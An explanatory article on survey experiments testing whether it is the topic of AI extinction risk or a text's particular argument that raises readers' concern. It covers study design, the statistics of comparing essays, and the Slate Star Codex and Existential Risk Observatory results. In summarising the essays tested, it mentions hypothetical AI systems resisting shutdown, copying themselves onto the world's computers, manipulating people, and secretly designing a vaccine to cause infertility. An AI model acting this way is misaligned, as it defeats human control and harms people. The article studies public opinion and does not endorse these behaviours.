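# Does the topic or the argument raise concern about AI risk?

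## What topic exposure and argument content mean, and how studies separate them

People who read a serious text about the dangers of advanced AI tend to finish it more concerned than they began. But when researchers give different texts to comparable groups of readers, no text clearly raises concern more than the others. The blog post *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) reported a test of four essays in which average concern rose by half a point on a ten-point scale, and the differences between the essays were too small to distinguish from chance.

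In these studies, AI risk means the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a catastrophe of similar size. In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) records expert estimates of the odds from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks).

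Researchers measure the public's view of AI risk in two main ways. One is concern, a person's own rating of how worried they are. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of extinction risks, measured it on a scale from 0 to 10 in April 2023. The other is a risk estimate, which is a probability. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), the small research group AI Impacts asked Americans how likely very advanced AI would be to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. A person's concern may not match their estimate. Someone who puts the chance at 1% because they think the danger is remote may still worry a great deal about a total loss, and more than someone who says 30% but thinks the danger is decades away.

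Topic exposure means reading or watching anything serious about AI risk, whatever case it makes. Argument content means the reasons a text gives for thinking AI is dangerous. Suppose one essay argues that an AI with almost any goal would resist shutdown, because it can't reach the goal once it is switched off. Another argues that companies in a race will skip safety work. Readers of the two essays get the same topic exposure but different argument content.

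### What a text can vary

Real essays usually differ in more complicated ways than those two. They can differ in topic, the harm they describe, the reasoning for how that harm would happen, and style or source. People who argue over whether "content" matters often misunderstand each other because they switch between harm, reasoning and style without noticing.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) studied content in the sense of which harm a message describes. In a message test with 1,063 respondents, it found that threats to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and that existential risk had the least in every demographic group. This is evidence that some harms mobilise people more than others, but not that one argument for extinction risk works better than another.

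AI Impacts came closer to varying only the reasoning. Each participant saw one of ten arguments that AI threatens humanity, or a control passage, so the harm stayed roughly the same across arguments while the reasoning changed. One argument was based on a comparison of AI to a second intelligent species, another on the speed of change, and another on what experts believe.

Style is hard to isolate because making an example more vivid can also change the argument. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* advises against examples like asking an AI to copy a strawberry down to the last cell, and prefers a scenario in which AI systems earn money, rent more hardware and soon number in the billions. That scenario is easier to picture, but it also gives a different reason for fear, the AI systems' numbers and economic power, and a reader who finds it more alarming may be responding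 to that.

The effect of the source can also be hard to separate from the effect of the content. The Existential Risk Observatory found that over 80% of participants placed some trust in The Economist, compared with about 58% for Fox News, and suggested that reputable outlets raise awareness more. But the outlets carried different pieces. The Economist's item was about stopping AI from going rogue, while one of the two Fox items showed the White House responding to concerns about AI development.

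### The ladder of comparisons

To separate the effect of the topic from that of the argument, researchers need a series of groups in which each differs from the one before it in one respect. Everyone in the groups below answers the same questions twice, and the groups differ only in what happens between the two rounds.

| Between the two rounds of questions, the group... | The step up from the row above isolates... |
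|---|---|
| reads nothing | (starting point: the effect of answering twice) |
| reads an unrelated text | the effect of reading anything at all in a study |
| reads about AI, without any danger | the effect of having AI in mind |
| reads any serious text on AI risk | the effect of hearing that AI may be dangerous |
| reads the best argument for AI risk | the effect of that argument over an ordinary one |

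The no-reading group matters because measuring an attitude can change it. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, give the example of a weight-loss trial in which the initial weigh-in might prompt people to lose weight. Similarly, a person who has never thought about extinction from AI gives a hasty first answer and perhaps a more considered one ten minutes later, even without reading an essay. Outside events can also change attitudes during a study. In one 1940 study, students were reading Nazi propaganda when France fell, and the news probably affected their attitudes more than the reading did. This is a minor worry in a survey that people finish in one sitting.

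A placebo text is a text that makes no case for AI risk. Researchers give it to a comparison group so they can subtract the effects of taking part, such as the effort of reading, the passage of time and the awareness of being in a study. A single placebo text may also have some influence of its own. In *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Porter and Velez (2021) found that researchers use placebos inconsistently, and recommended averaging over many when nobody knows exactly which side effects the placebo should capture. They used a language model to write 5,000 placebo texts.

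A text about AI that doesn't mention a danger is hard to find. Field's comparison article, from WIRED, left out existential risk but described a technique for blocking the malicious use of AI, which is also a danger. AI Impacts wrote a control passage about AI's contribution to music production, but introduced it with the same line as the real arguments, which said that an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity would follow. That line exposed the control group to the topic. Comparisons with either text therefore probably understate the effect of topic exposure.

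To test whether the best argument raises more concern than "any serious text" would, researchers have to average over several serious texts, because a single text always contains its own argument. They also have to name the best argument before they see the scores, or test it again on new people, because the top-scoring text in a small study is usually ahead partly by luck.

In a before-and-after study, people answer the same questions before and after reading a text, and there is no comparison group. Any rise in concern therefore combines the effects of answering twice, reading something, thinking about AI, hearing that AI may be dangerous, and the particular argument, and researchers cannot separate them. Campbell and Stanley present this design as a "bad example", though they accept that it is worth using when nothing better is possible. Researchers can compare texts by running a separate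 study for each, but unless they assigned the texts at random, the groups may have differed from the start.

A before-and-after study is weaker because it has no comparison group. Researchers can fix this by randomly assigning people to different texts and comparing the groups. Random assignment lets them attribute a difference between groups to the text, allowing for chance variation. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, builds on this point. Researchers can still ask the questions before people read the texts as well as after. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested this in six political science experiments with 13,163 people. Asking the questions beforehand slightly shrank the effects and made the estimates much more precise.

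Even with a good placebo, a demand effect may remain, meaning a change in answers that comes from guessing what the researcher hopes to find. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) distinguishes this from the Hawthorne effect, where people behave differently because they know someone is observing them, and from the tendency to give socially approved answers. Subtracting the change among placebo readers removes the Hawthorne effect, because they also know they are in a study. The demand effect remains because someone who has just read three pages about AI killing people can guess which answer the researcher wants, while a text about gardening gives no clue. If readers change their answers to please the researcher, the change looks like an effect of the topic. Comparing two AI risk texts should remove most of the demand effect, because readers of either text would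 guess the same answer.

Mummolo and Peterson tested for demand effects by telling some of their more than 12,000 respondents what each experiment was for, and the results did not change. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the later evidence and judge the likely impact limited. These findings apply best to randomized comparisons. One reason Mummolo and Peterson give for their result is that each participant usually sees a single version of the material and has to work out the rest of the design. A person who answers a question about AI risk, reads an alarming article and then answers the same question again has much less to work out.

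### The observed change as a sum

The ladder reduces to a piece of bookkeeping. For a group that reads one text:

**observed change = survey effect + topic effect + argument effect + chance**

The survey effect covers everything that comes from taking part, including repeated questions and any demand effect. The topic effect is what a serious AI risk text adds on average, including the small push from having AI in mind at all. The argument effect is how much one text's reasons raise or lower its effect relative to that average, so argument effects average out to zero across all texts. Their standard deviation is the spread between arguments. Differences in harm, style or source also count towards the argument effect unless the researcher holds them constant. Real effects may not simply add up, as the shrinkage that Jordan and colleagues found suggests, but the sum is close enough to reason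 with.

In a hypothetical study, three groups of 100 people rate their concern from 0 to 10 before and after reading. Essay A has the better argument.

| Group | Survey effect | Topic effect | Argument effect | Chance | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Essay B | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0.7 |
| Unrelated text | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The researchers see only the last column. With Essay A alone, they would have a before-and-after study showing a rise of 0.9, which a strong argument, a strong topic or very suggestible participants could explain equally well. The unrelated text lets them subtract 0.2, leaving 0.7 for Essay A and 0.5 for Essay B. These average 0.6, the true topic effect. However, every number in the last column would be the same if half of this 0.6 came from readers trying to please the researchers.

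### Standard error and the difference that goes missing

The study is less accurate about the arguments. The observed gap between the essays is 0.2, but the true gap is 0.4. The weight such a gap deserves depends on its standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance alone. The standard error of one group's average is the standard deviation (how much individuals vary) divided by the square root of the number of people, as given in *Biostatistics as a Tool for Medical Research*. If individual changes in the invented study have a standard deviation of 2 points, each group's average has a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2. The gap between two groups includes the error in both averages, so its standard error is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28.

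Essay A's rise of 0.9 is four and a half standard errors from zero, too far to attribute to luck. The gap of 0.2 between the essays is less than one standard error. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time when there is no true difference, which takes roughly two standard errors. So they would report that both essays raised concern and that the essays did not differ significantly. This is the same pattern that makes the real studies puzzling, and it appears here even though Essay A's true effect, once the survey effect is removed, is twice Essay B's (0.8 against 0.4).

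*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes doctors making this mistake. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had shown that 1,800 were needed, and its investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective. But their 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, included gaps in the cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. In another case, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a statistically significant effect, but the combined results of all 24 showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

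The interval is therefore more informative than the verdict. In the invented study it runs from about −0.35 to 0.75, so the data are consistent with either a modest lead for Essay B or a lead for Essay A larger than the whole topic effect. A narrow interval around zero would be evidence that the arguments are equal, and power calculations show how many readers a study needs to get one.

Explanations of the puzzle differ over which term of the sum is large, and more than one can be. The exposure explanation says that the topic causes most of the rise in concern, so almost any serious text will produce it. The survey explanation says that much of the rise comes from repeated questions and from participants giving the answers they think researchers want, so it would shrink against a proper comparison group. The content explanation says that arguments differ enough to matter, but the studies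 were too small or tested too narrow a range of texts to show it.

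## The case that exposure to the topic does the work

The exposure explanation comes mainly from the 2016 experiment that Slate Star Codex reported. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, had been writing an essay to persuade people about AI risk and wanted to know whether somebody else's essay already worked better. He found four essays that worked about equally well, and a reader of the results suggested that the arguments in them hadn't mattered.

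### What the participants read

In *AI Persuasion Experiment*, Alexander invited everyone to read an essay explaining AI risk and answer questions about it. He especially wanted people who knew nothing about the subject or thought it was stupid. He told participants to stop reading if they got bored, because holding a reader's attention is part of being persuasive. The experiment had 3,627 participants.

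Participants got one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their birth date. A birth date has nothing to do with a person's views on AI, so this serves the same purpose as random assignment, though it isn't strictly random. Alexander hosted all five essays on his blog without their authors' names. About 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay, and 67% had no idea. About 70% finished their essay, and another 22% read at least half.

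The main question, which Alexander chose in advance, was how concerned people were about AI risk overall, on a scale from 1 to 10. About half of them answered it both before and after reading. The rest answered only after reading, because he worried that people would anchor on their first answer. The two groups changed in the same way, so he combined them.

Two of the four AI risk essays dwell on how quickly AI could overtake people. In *The AI Revolution*, Urban (2015) uses historical analogies to argue that progress will come much faster than we expect. Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, summarises the essay's central idea, a feedback loop in which an AI about as clever as a village idiot improves itself until it matches Einstein and then finds the next improvement easier. Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, lists two parts to the series, and only the title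 of the second mentions extinction. Alexander's results post names only the first part. If participants read only that part, they got a long case that superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than any human) may arrive soon, and probably much less about why it would be dangerous.

Alexander's own entry was a draft of *Superintelligence FAQ*, a list of questions and answers. In the published version, he also compares AI with village idiots and Einstein and describes a feedback loop. In one of his examples, an AI starts the year making a breakthrough every nine days, and each breakthrough speeds it up by 10%. By the end of March it makes one every second. He then considers the objection that a single program in a supercomputer couldn't do much harm. He replies that it could manipulate people as skilled demagogues do, and could copy itself onto the world's computers. The style is conversational,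 and each heading is something a sceptic might ask.

The other two essays are harder to describe, because most of the information about them in the results post comes from readers' complaints in the comments. Lyle Cantor's *Russell, Bostrom, And The Risk Of AI* was the shortest, by his own estimate about a fifth as long as the others. Its tone was academic, and Cantor said he was trying not to make readers wonder if he was crazy. He thought the main obstacle was the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an AI can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, including a stupid one. So he told the story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips, raised the objection that an intelligent machine would see how pointless this was, and answered it. One reader felt that the essay relied too heavily on important people being worried.

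Michael Cohen's *Extinction Risk From Artificial Intelligence* opened by presenting human extinction as the default outcome, according to one participant, then described in detail how a superintelligence might act. It was about 19 pages long, including pictures. Another participant found the jokes and pictures condescending and hated the essay so much that he couldn't begin to assess the argument.

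The fifth essay, the placebo, was *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (Carroll, 2016). It disputes the argument that we probably live in a computer simulation because simulated people would greatly outnumber real ones. Alexander summarizes the objection in *The View From Ground Level*. Most simulated universes would sit at the lowest level, where nobody has the computing power to run simulations of their own. If we are typical, we should expect to live in one of those, but the argument starts by observing that our universe does seem able to run simulations. Carroll, a physicist, also questions whether we are typical observers.

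The placebo was an odd choice because it is about computers that contain minds. One participant said it gave her a new reason to doubt that humans could ever build human-level AI. Others recognized it as a placebo at once. The invitation had promised everyone an essay on AI risk, so some placebo readers were confused about how theirs was related.

### What changed

Average concern rose by 0.5 points. All five groups finished with averages between 5 and 6. The four AI risk essays differed significantly from the placebo but not from one another.

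Slate Star Codex charts the group averages but doesn't state the gap between the essays and the placebo in points. If the rise of 0.5 covers all five groups, the groups were equal in size, and placebo readers did not become less concerned, then the four essay groups rose by an average of at most 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6 points, and the gap can't be larger than that. The gap was also statistically significant. If ratings varied between people by about 2.5 points, which is a guess, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.1 and would need to be at least 0.2 to be significant. So the essays probably raised concern by 0.2 to 0.6 points more than the placebo did. The lower half of that range is more likely if placebo readers also became more concerned, as one reader's tally of the data suggests many did.

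Participants also answered five questions about particular steps in the case for AI risk, again on a scale from 1 to 10.

| How likely is it that... | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| we invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 | +0.2 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 1 year? | 4.8 | 5.2 | +0.4 |
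| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 | +0.4 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 | +0.3 |

Every nonzero change was statistically significant. The ratings aren't probabilities, so a 5 doesn't mean 50%. One commenter asked whether someone who chose 1 meant 14%, 1% or zero. People who accept the steps of the argument also aren't necessarily concerned. Four people gave the maximum answer to the questions about human-level AI, hostility and defeat, but rated their concern at 1 or 2.

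A month later, in *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, Alexander asked the same people to answer again without reading anything, and 2,347 did. Average concern had fallen by about 0.2 points, and he estimated that roughly two-thirds of the original effect remained. All four essay groups were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group.

The follow-up is weaker evidence than the original experiment. More than a third of the participants didn't return, and those who did may have cared more about the subject. The form also had no option at first for birth dates ending in 8, which half of the placebo group had. A placebo reader who chose 9 instead would have stayed in the right group, but one who chose 7 would have been counted as a reader of Cohen's essay. A commenter noticed early and Alexander corrected the form, so the mistake probably affected few people.

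Cantor's readers did much worse than the other groups over the month, losing most of their gain, and Alexander attributed this to noise. A commenter signing as Sonata Green pointed out that, on the chart, Cantor's readers were now further from the other essay groups than from the placebo group. If the gap from the placebo group was significant, it is hard to see why the larger gap from the other essay groups should be noise. The best defence of Alexander's view is that he had no reason to single out Cantor's group until he saw it drop. The lowest of four groups will usually look rather low, so stronger evidence should be needed to treat its result as more than noise. Still, this is the clearest sign in the experiment that the choice of essay might make a difference.

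### Salem's reading

A commenter signing as Salem said the effect was the same whatever people read. To Salem, the most obvious interpretation was that logical arguments weren't persuading people, and that reading an essay had simply made AI risk come to mind more readily. Another commenter joked that it might be enough to make people read the words "AI risk" over and over.

Psychologists have good evidence that ease of recall affects judgements of this kind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people listened to a list of men's and women's names. Either the men or the women were more famous, but the more famous sex always had slightly fewer names. Of the 99 people who judged whether their list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the more famous sex.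 They did so without being given any argument for it, because the famous names were easier to remember.

But the experiment doesn't fit well with a simple version of Salem's reading, in which having AI risk on people's minds is enough to raise their concern. The placebo readers had it on their minds too, since they had signed up to read about it and answered half a dozen questions about it at the end. Yet they finished less concerned than the people who read about the danger itself. So reading about the danger must have raised concern more than thinking about the topic did, unless the difference comes from participants trying to please Alexander.

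Research on imagination suggests that people might become more concerned about a risk just by imagining it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John S. Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) reported that people thought a candidate more likely to win if they had just imagined his victory, even though imagining it gave them no new information about the race.

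Explaining an event has a similar effect. Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977), in *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide or a run for political office. The researchers then told them that the event was made up and that nobody knew what had become of the patient. People still considered the event they had explained more likely, as did people who knew from the start that it was hypothetical. The explanation seems to stay with people even after the reason for producing it has gone.

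In its strongest form, Salem's reading is that picturing a disaster makes it seem more likely, whether or not the reasoning is good. Any serious essay on AI risk takes the reader through a sequence of events that ends in disaster, and the reader has to picture how one step could lead to the next. A mediocre essay can therefore make disaster seem more likely about as well as an excellent one. Carroll's essay on simulations has less effect because it gives the reader no disaster to picture.

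In a review of this research, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) proposed that people who imagine or explain an outcome become more confident in it because they temporarily treat it as true and interpret the evidence from that point of view. They become less confident if they have to consider how the opposite could happen. Readers of an essay arguing that AI is risky seldom have to spend as long considering how things might go well.

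These studies do not apply fully, because their participants usually had to imagine or explain things themselves, while the participants in 2016 only had to read. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) showed in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* that this difference can matter. They described the benefits of cable television to some householders and asked others to imagine enjoying them at home. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only received the description. An essay might have either effect, depending on how it is written.

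Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, asked students to imagine catching an invented illness. When the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, students who imagined them thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, imagining them made the illness seem less likely. So even if concern about AI risk comes entirely from imagining the scenario, a text with a scenario that nobody can picture ought to raise less concern than other texts, and might even reassure people.

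### Testing the reading against the results

If exposure to the topic is what raises concern, different essays should have about the same effect. In 2016 they did, even though readers' comments disagreed sharply about which essays were good. Some readers thought Cantor's was boring and wordy, and one gave up in the second paragraph. Others thought Urban's was easily the worst and complained that its graphs of human progress had no units. Both essays raised concern about as much as the others. Cantor's did so with a fifth of the words, so the amount of exposure doesn't seem to have mattered much either, at least on the first day.

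But equal effects don't show that arguments are useless, because the four essays shared much of their reasoning. Urban's and Alexander's both rely on a machine that improves itself, and both use the example of the village idiot and Einstein. Alexander adapted much of his from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose name is also in Cantor's title. If the essays' arguments were about equally convincing, concern would also have risen by about the same amount among readers who responded only to the arguments. Salem's inference would be much stronger if one of the essays had made a bad argument, or none, and had still raised concern by half a point. The experiment was also too small to rule out moderate differences between the essays' effects.

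If Salem is right, readers should also become more worried about steps that their essay barely discussed. For example, an essay about how fast AI will improve should make hostile AI seem more likely too, because it makes the whole subject feel more threatening. There is a hint of this in Alexander's results. He found little evidence that any essay did better than the others on any particular step, which surprised him because the essays emphasised different steps. He suggested that people who became more convinced in general might have raised all their answers, but said the data were too noisy to be sure.

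Johnson and Tversky found a much clearer case of this in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983). They asked people to read a short newspaper report of a tragic death and then to estimate how often various misfortunes occur. The report raised people's estimates just as much for risks unrelated to the death as for related ones. Mood seems to have been the cause, since a cheerful story lowered the estimates. If the AI risk essays worked this way, their readers should also have become more worried about pandemics or nuclear war. Alexander asked only about AI, so it isn't known whether they did.

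The table only loosely fits a general rise in alarm. The average answer to the question about superintelligence within 30 years did not change, although it started high and had less room to rise. The largest changes were on hostility and on superintelligence within a year. At least two of the essays argued at length that AI could improve very quickly, so this pattern is roughly what we would expect if people were responding to the arguments. However, the averages combine all the essays, and a difference of 0.2 points between questions is weak evidence.

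If exposure raises concern, newcomers should also move further, since people who have already read a lot about AI risk have had most of their exposure. Only about 2% of this audience had never heard of the debate, and 60% had at least a pretty good familiarity with it, so Alexander looked at the 38%, around 1,000 people, who had only a little. Their concern rose by 0.8 points, which he judged not very different from the overall average of 0.5, given the smaller sample.

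That comparison probably understates the difference, because the overall average includes the less familiar group. If ratings rose by 0.8 among the 38% who were less familiar and by 0.5 overall, they rose by only about 0.3 among the other 62%, less than half as much. With about 500 less familiar readers and 800 others rating themselves both before and after, and with individual changes that vary by about 2 points, a difference of 0.5 would be more than four standard errors. These figures are rough and assume that Alexander calculated both averages in the same way. Some of the difference could also arise because people who knew more about AI risk tended to be more concerned already, so they had less room to move up the scale.

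Even a solid difference here wouldn't favour exposure over arguments. Someone who has read little about AI risk has had less exposure to the topic and has also heard fewer of the arguments, so we would expect a larger change under either explanation. It would be more useful to know whether the less familiar readers responded differently to different essays, since the reasoning would have been new to them, but Alexander's report doesn't break the result down this way.

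The persistence of the effect counts against a purely momentary effect of salience. The follow-up survey reminded everyone of AI risk equally, including the placebo readers. If the essays had only brought the subject to mind, or put people in a gloomy mood, the groups' levels of concern should have converged within the month. Only Cantor's readers came close to the placebo group. So readers seem to have retained something from the essays. It may have been a memorable picture of how a disaster would unfold, as the imagination research would lead us to expect, or a general sense that AI risk is a serious subject. It could also have been the arguments. The drop among Cantor's readers, if it was real, might mean that people retain less from a short essay than a long one, or less from a less engaging essay.

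A better way to separate these possibilities would be to give some people a serious essay arguing that AI is not dangerous. It would bring the subject to mind about as well as the other essays, so it should raise concern if salience is what matters and lower it if readers are following the argument. The imagination research is consistent with either result, depending on whether the essay mostly describes the disaster it argues against or gives a convincing picture of things going well. One commenter on the 2016 results guessed that an essay for almost any position would have moved this blog's readers about as far, because they liked to think of themselves as open to reason. If so, a half-point rise is better evidence of how these readers respond to essays than of AI risk. The experiment didn't include an essay arguing that AI is not dangerous, and one commenter who asked for the most persuasive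 case against worrying about AI said he didn't know of a good one.

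## Before-and-after studies of news articles and op-eds

The participants in the 2016 experiment chose to read a long essay on a blog they already followed, but most people encounter AI risk in news items that take a few minutes. The Existential Risk Observatory tested 17 such items in two rounds, in December 2022 and April 2023. It used the before-and-after design, so the rises it found include any effect of the survey itself.

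### The first round

Alexia Georgiadis ran the December 2022 round for the Observatory. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website where researchers find survey participants, and tested ten items on 50 people each (Otto, 2023, *Paper Summary*). Seven of the items were in English, including a video of Elon Musk's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, a CNN report about Stephen Hawking's fears and a 500-word explainer from Vox. The other three were Dutch newspaper articles.

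Georgiadis measured awareness by asking participants to rank the events they believed could cause human extinction in the next century. She counted someone as more aware if they ranked AI higher the second time, or named it after leaving it out at first. On average, 40% of participants became more aware by this measure, with a range of 26% to 64% across items. She also asked participants for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction within the century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

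The awareness count treats anyone who moved AI down the list or dropped it as unaffected, so random changes in people's answers raise the total. Vasco Grilo, a commenter, made a similar objection to counting how many risk estimates rose, and Otto replied that the paper also compares average changes. The averages are more informative because falls cancel rises.

Even so, 40% is lower than one might expect, given that participants were asked what might end humanity right after reading or watching something about AI doing so. Only about 7% of the Americans had named AI beforehand, so around half of the participants probably left it out both times. Naming AI would have been the easiest way to please the researcher. Some may have repeated their first list to save effort, but participants don't seem to have simply given the expected answer.

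### The second round

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven new items, each on 50 Americans. It kept both earlier measures and added a rating of concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Share who became more aware | Rise in mean risk estimate (points) | Rise in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI from going rogue | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
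| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, op-ed by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, op-ed by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article, an AI "godfather" on extinction | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video, the White House on AI concerns | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

In the second round, concern rose by an average of 1.2 points and the risk estimate by about 7.6. The estimate had risen by 6.8 points in the first round, which used entirely different items and included some Dutch participants. The exposure explanation predicts similar increases despite these differences, but so does the survey explanation, because the procedure was nearly the same both times.

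Before seeing any material, 6.9% of participants in the December round named AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 12.3% in the April round. The Existential Risk Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but the increase was 78%, because 12.3 is 178% *of* 6.9. The Observatory suggests that press coverage after the release of ChatGPT was responsible, and at least 80% of participants in every April survey knew of the chatbot. The share has since risen to 34% in 2026, according to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which describes the method as rough. Repeating these studies today would reach fewer people who had never connected AI with extinction.

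The Existential Risk Observatory also asked the April participants about a six-month pause in training AI systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI* reports that support for a voluntary pause by AI companies rose from 24% to 39%, and support for a government ban if the companies didn't act rose from 22% to 35%. Support for a voluntary pause ended highest, at 54%, among people who saw the CNN and CNBC items, which both argued for a pause. In a Fox News survey, support fell. So a text's content may affect what people want done more than how worried they are. However, the 54% is a final level, not a change, and those two groups may have been more supportive of a pause from the start.

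### How much the items would differ by chance

The best items raised concern by 0.8 points more than the worst, a gap two-thirds the size of the average rise. This gap may not be a good reason to choose items carefully, because each item's average comes from only 50 people, and the averages would have differed even if all seven items worked equally well.

If individual changes in concern have a standard deviation of 2 points, each item's average has a standard error of 2/√50, or 0.28. When seven averages differ only by chance, the highest usually exceeds the lowest by about 2.7 standard errors. That is 0.76 points here, almost exactly the range that the Observatory found.

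The conclusion depends on the assumed standard deviation of 2. If people's changes varied less, a range of 0.8 would be less likely to arise by chance. The range would be statistically significant with a standard deviation below about 1.4. That seems low for an 11-point scale on which some people don't move at all and others move by four or five points, but it isn't impossible.

The check also doesn't show that the items had equal effects. If their true effects had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a quarter of the average rise, the expected range would be about 1.1, and a range of 0.8 would still not be unusual. With 50 people per item, the study can barely distinguish effects that vary this much from equal ones.

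The risk estimates are noisier. They rose by 4 to 11 points, and chance would typically produce a 7-point range like this if individual changes had a standard deviation of about 18 points. On a scale from 0 to 100, a few people can cause that much variation. One person who goes from 10% to 90% raises the average of a group of 50 by 1.6 points. The Existential Risk Observatory suspected that a few very high answers had lifted the averages, because the median estimate (the middle answer, which a few extreme answers barely affect) rose little in the CNN survey and both Fox surveys. In a reply to comments on the Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a team member said that many people "would just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they saw no danger from AI.

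### The White House clip

The White House video raised concern by 0.7 points, which is two and a half standard errors on the assumption above, and raised the risk estimate by about 8 points. Judging by its title, it should have been the least alarming item, because it shows a government responding to people's worries.

The title of Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* is misleading. The article describes an exchange at a press briefing and carries a clip with the same title. Fox News correspondent Peter Doocy told press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre that an expert expected a disaster if AI development went on. The expert was Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose op-ed in Time had just appeared. In the transcript in Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room*, people laugh when Doocy quotes Yudkowsky's line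 that "literally everyone on earth will die", and again when he asks whether Jean-Pierre agrees that this does not sound good. She answers several times that there is a comprehensive process in place.

If participants saw this exchange, they heard the most extreme version of the claim, with almost no argument for it, and then watched an official avoid the question. The clip would not have reassured them in any ordinary sense. Because it paired a frightening conclusion with so little argument, it would be a better test of the exposure explanation than a bland statement. It raised the risk estimate about as much as The Economist's item did.

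Yudkowsky's op-ed reaches the same conclusion as the clip but includes the argument for it, so the two can be roughly compared. The op-ed raised concern by 1.3 points and the clip by 0.7. Taken at face value, the claim alone accounted for about half of the op-ed's effect and the argument for the rest. But the gap of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.4, and the reporters' laughter in the clip could explain it as easily as the missing argument, because laughter signals to viewers that an idea isn't to be taken seriously.

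### Two op-eds in Time

The two *Time* op-eds are easier to compare because they share an outlet and a format. *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* (Barten and Yampolskiy, 2023) reads like a careful briefing. It begins with chatbots that had recently threatened their users, then turns to lost jobs and inequality. Barten and Yampolskiy go on to argue that an AI able to do AI research could improve itself, that nobody knows how to change such a system's goal, and that the system would resist the attempt. In one example, an AI asked for a universal vaccine concludes that a virus would mutate less if there were fewer humans, so it designs the vaccine to make people infertile. They end by asking for more safety researchers and recommending two books.

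Yudkowsky's op-ed in TIME is much less restrained. He compares humanity to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top computer program, and imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to laboratories to build artificial life. He demands an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and says governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing data centres. He also quotes an email from his partner about a child losing her first tooth.

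Concern rose by the same amount, 1.3 points, among readers of both op-eds. If the reasons, tone or demands made much difference to concern, the increases should have differed. But the average risk estimate rose by 11 points among Yudkowsky's readers and by about 4 among readers of the other op-ed.

One explanation is that the op-eds give different odds. Yudkowsky calls everyone's death the most likely result. Barten and Yampolskiy cite a survey in which nearly half of 731 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Participants in the first round gave an average estimate of 13.5% before reading, and someone with that estimate has little reason to change it after reading that experts say 10% or more. Such a reader could still become more worried after learning that experts take the danger seriously at all.

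The Fox items fit the same pattern. The White House clip, which quotes Yudkowsky's prediction, raised the estimate by about 8 points. The Fox article, whose headline describes extinction only as "not inconceivable", raised it by about 4. If this is right, risk estimates depend more on the number a text puts forward than on the reasons behind it.

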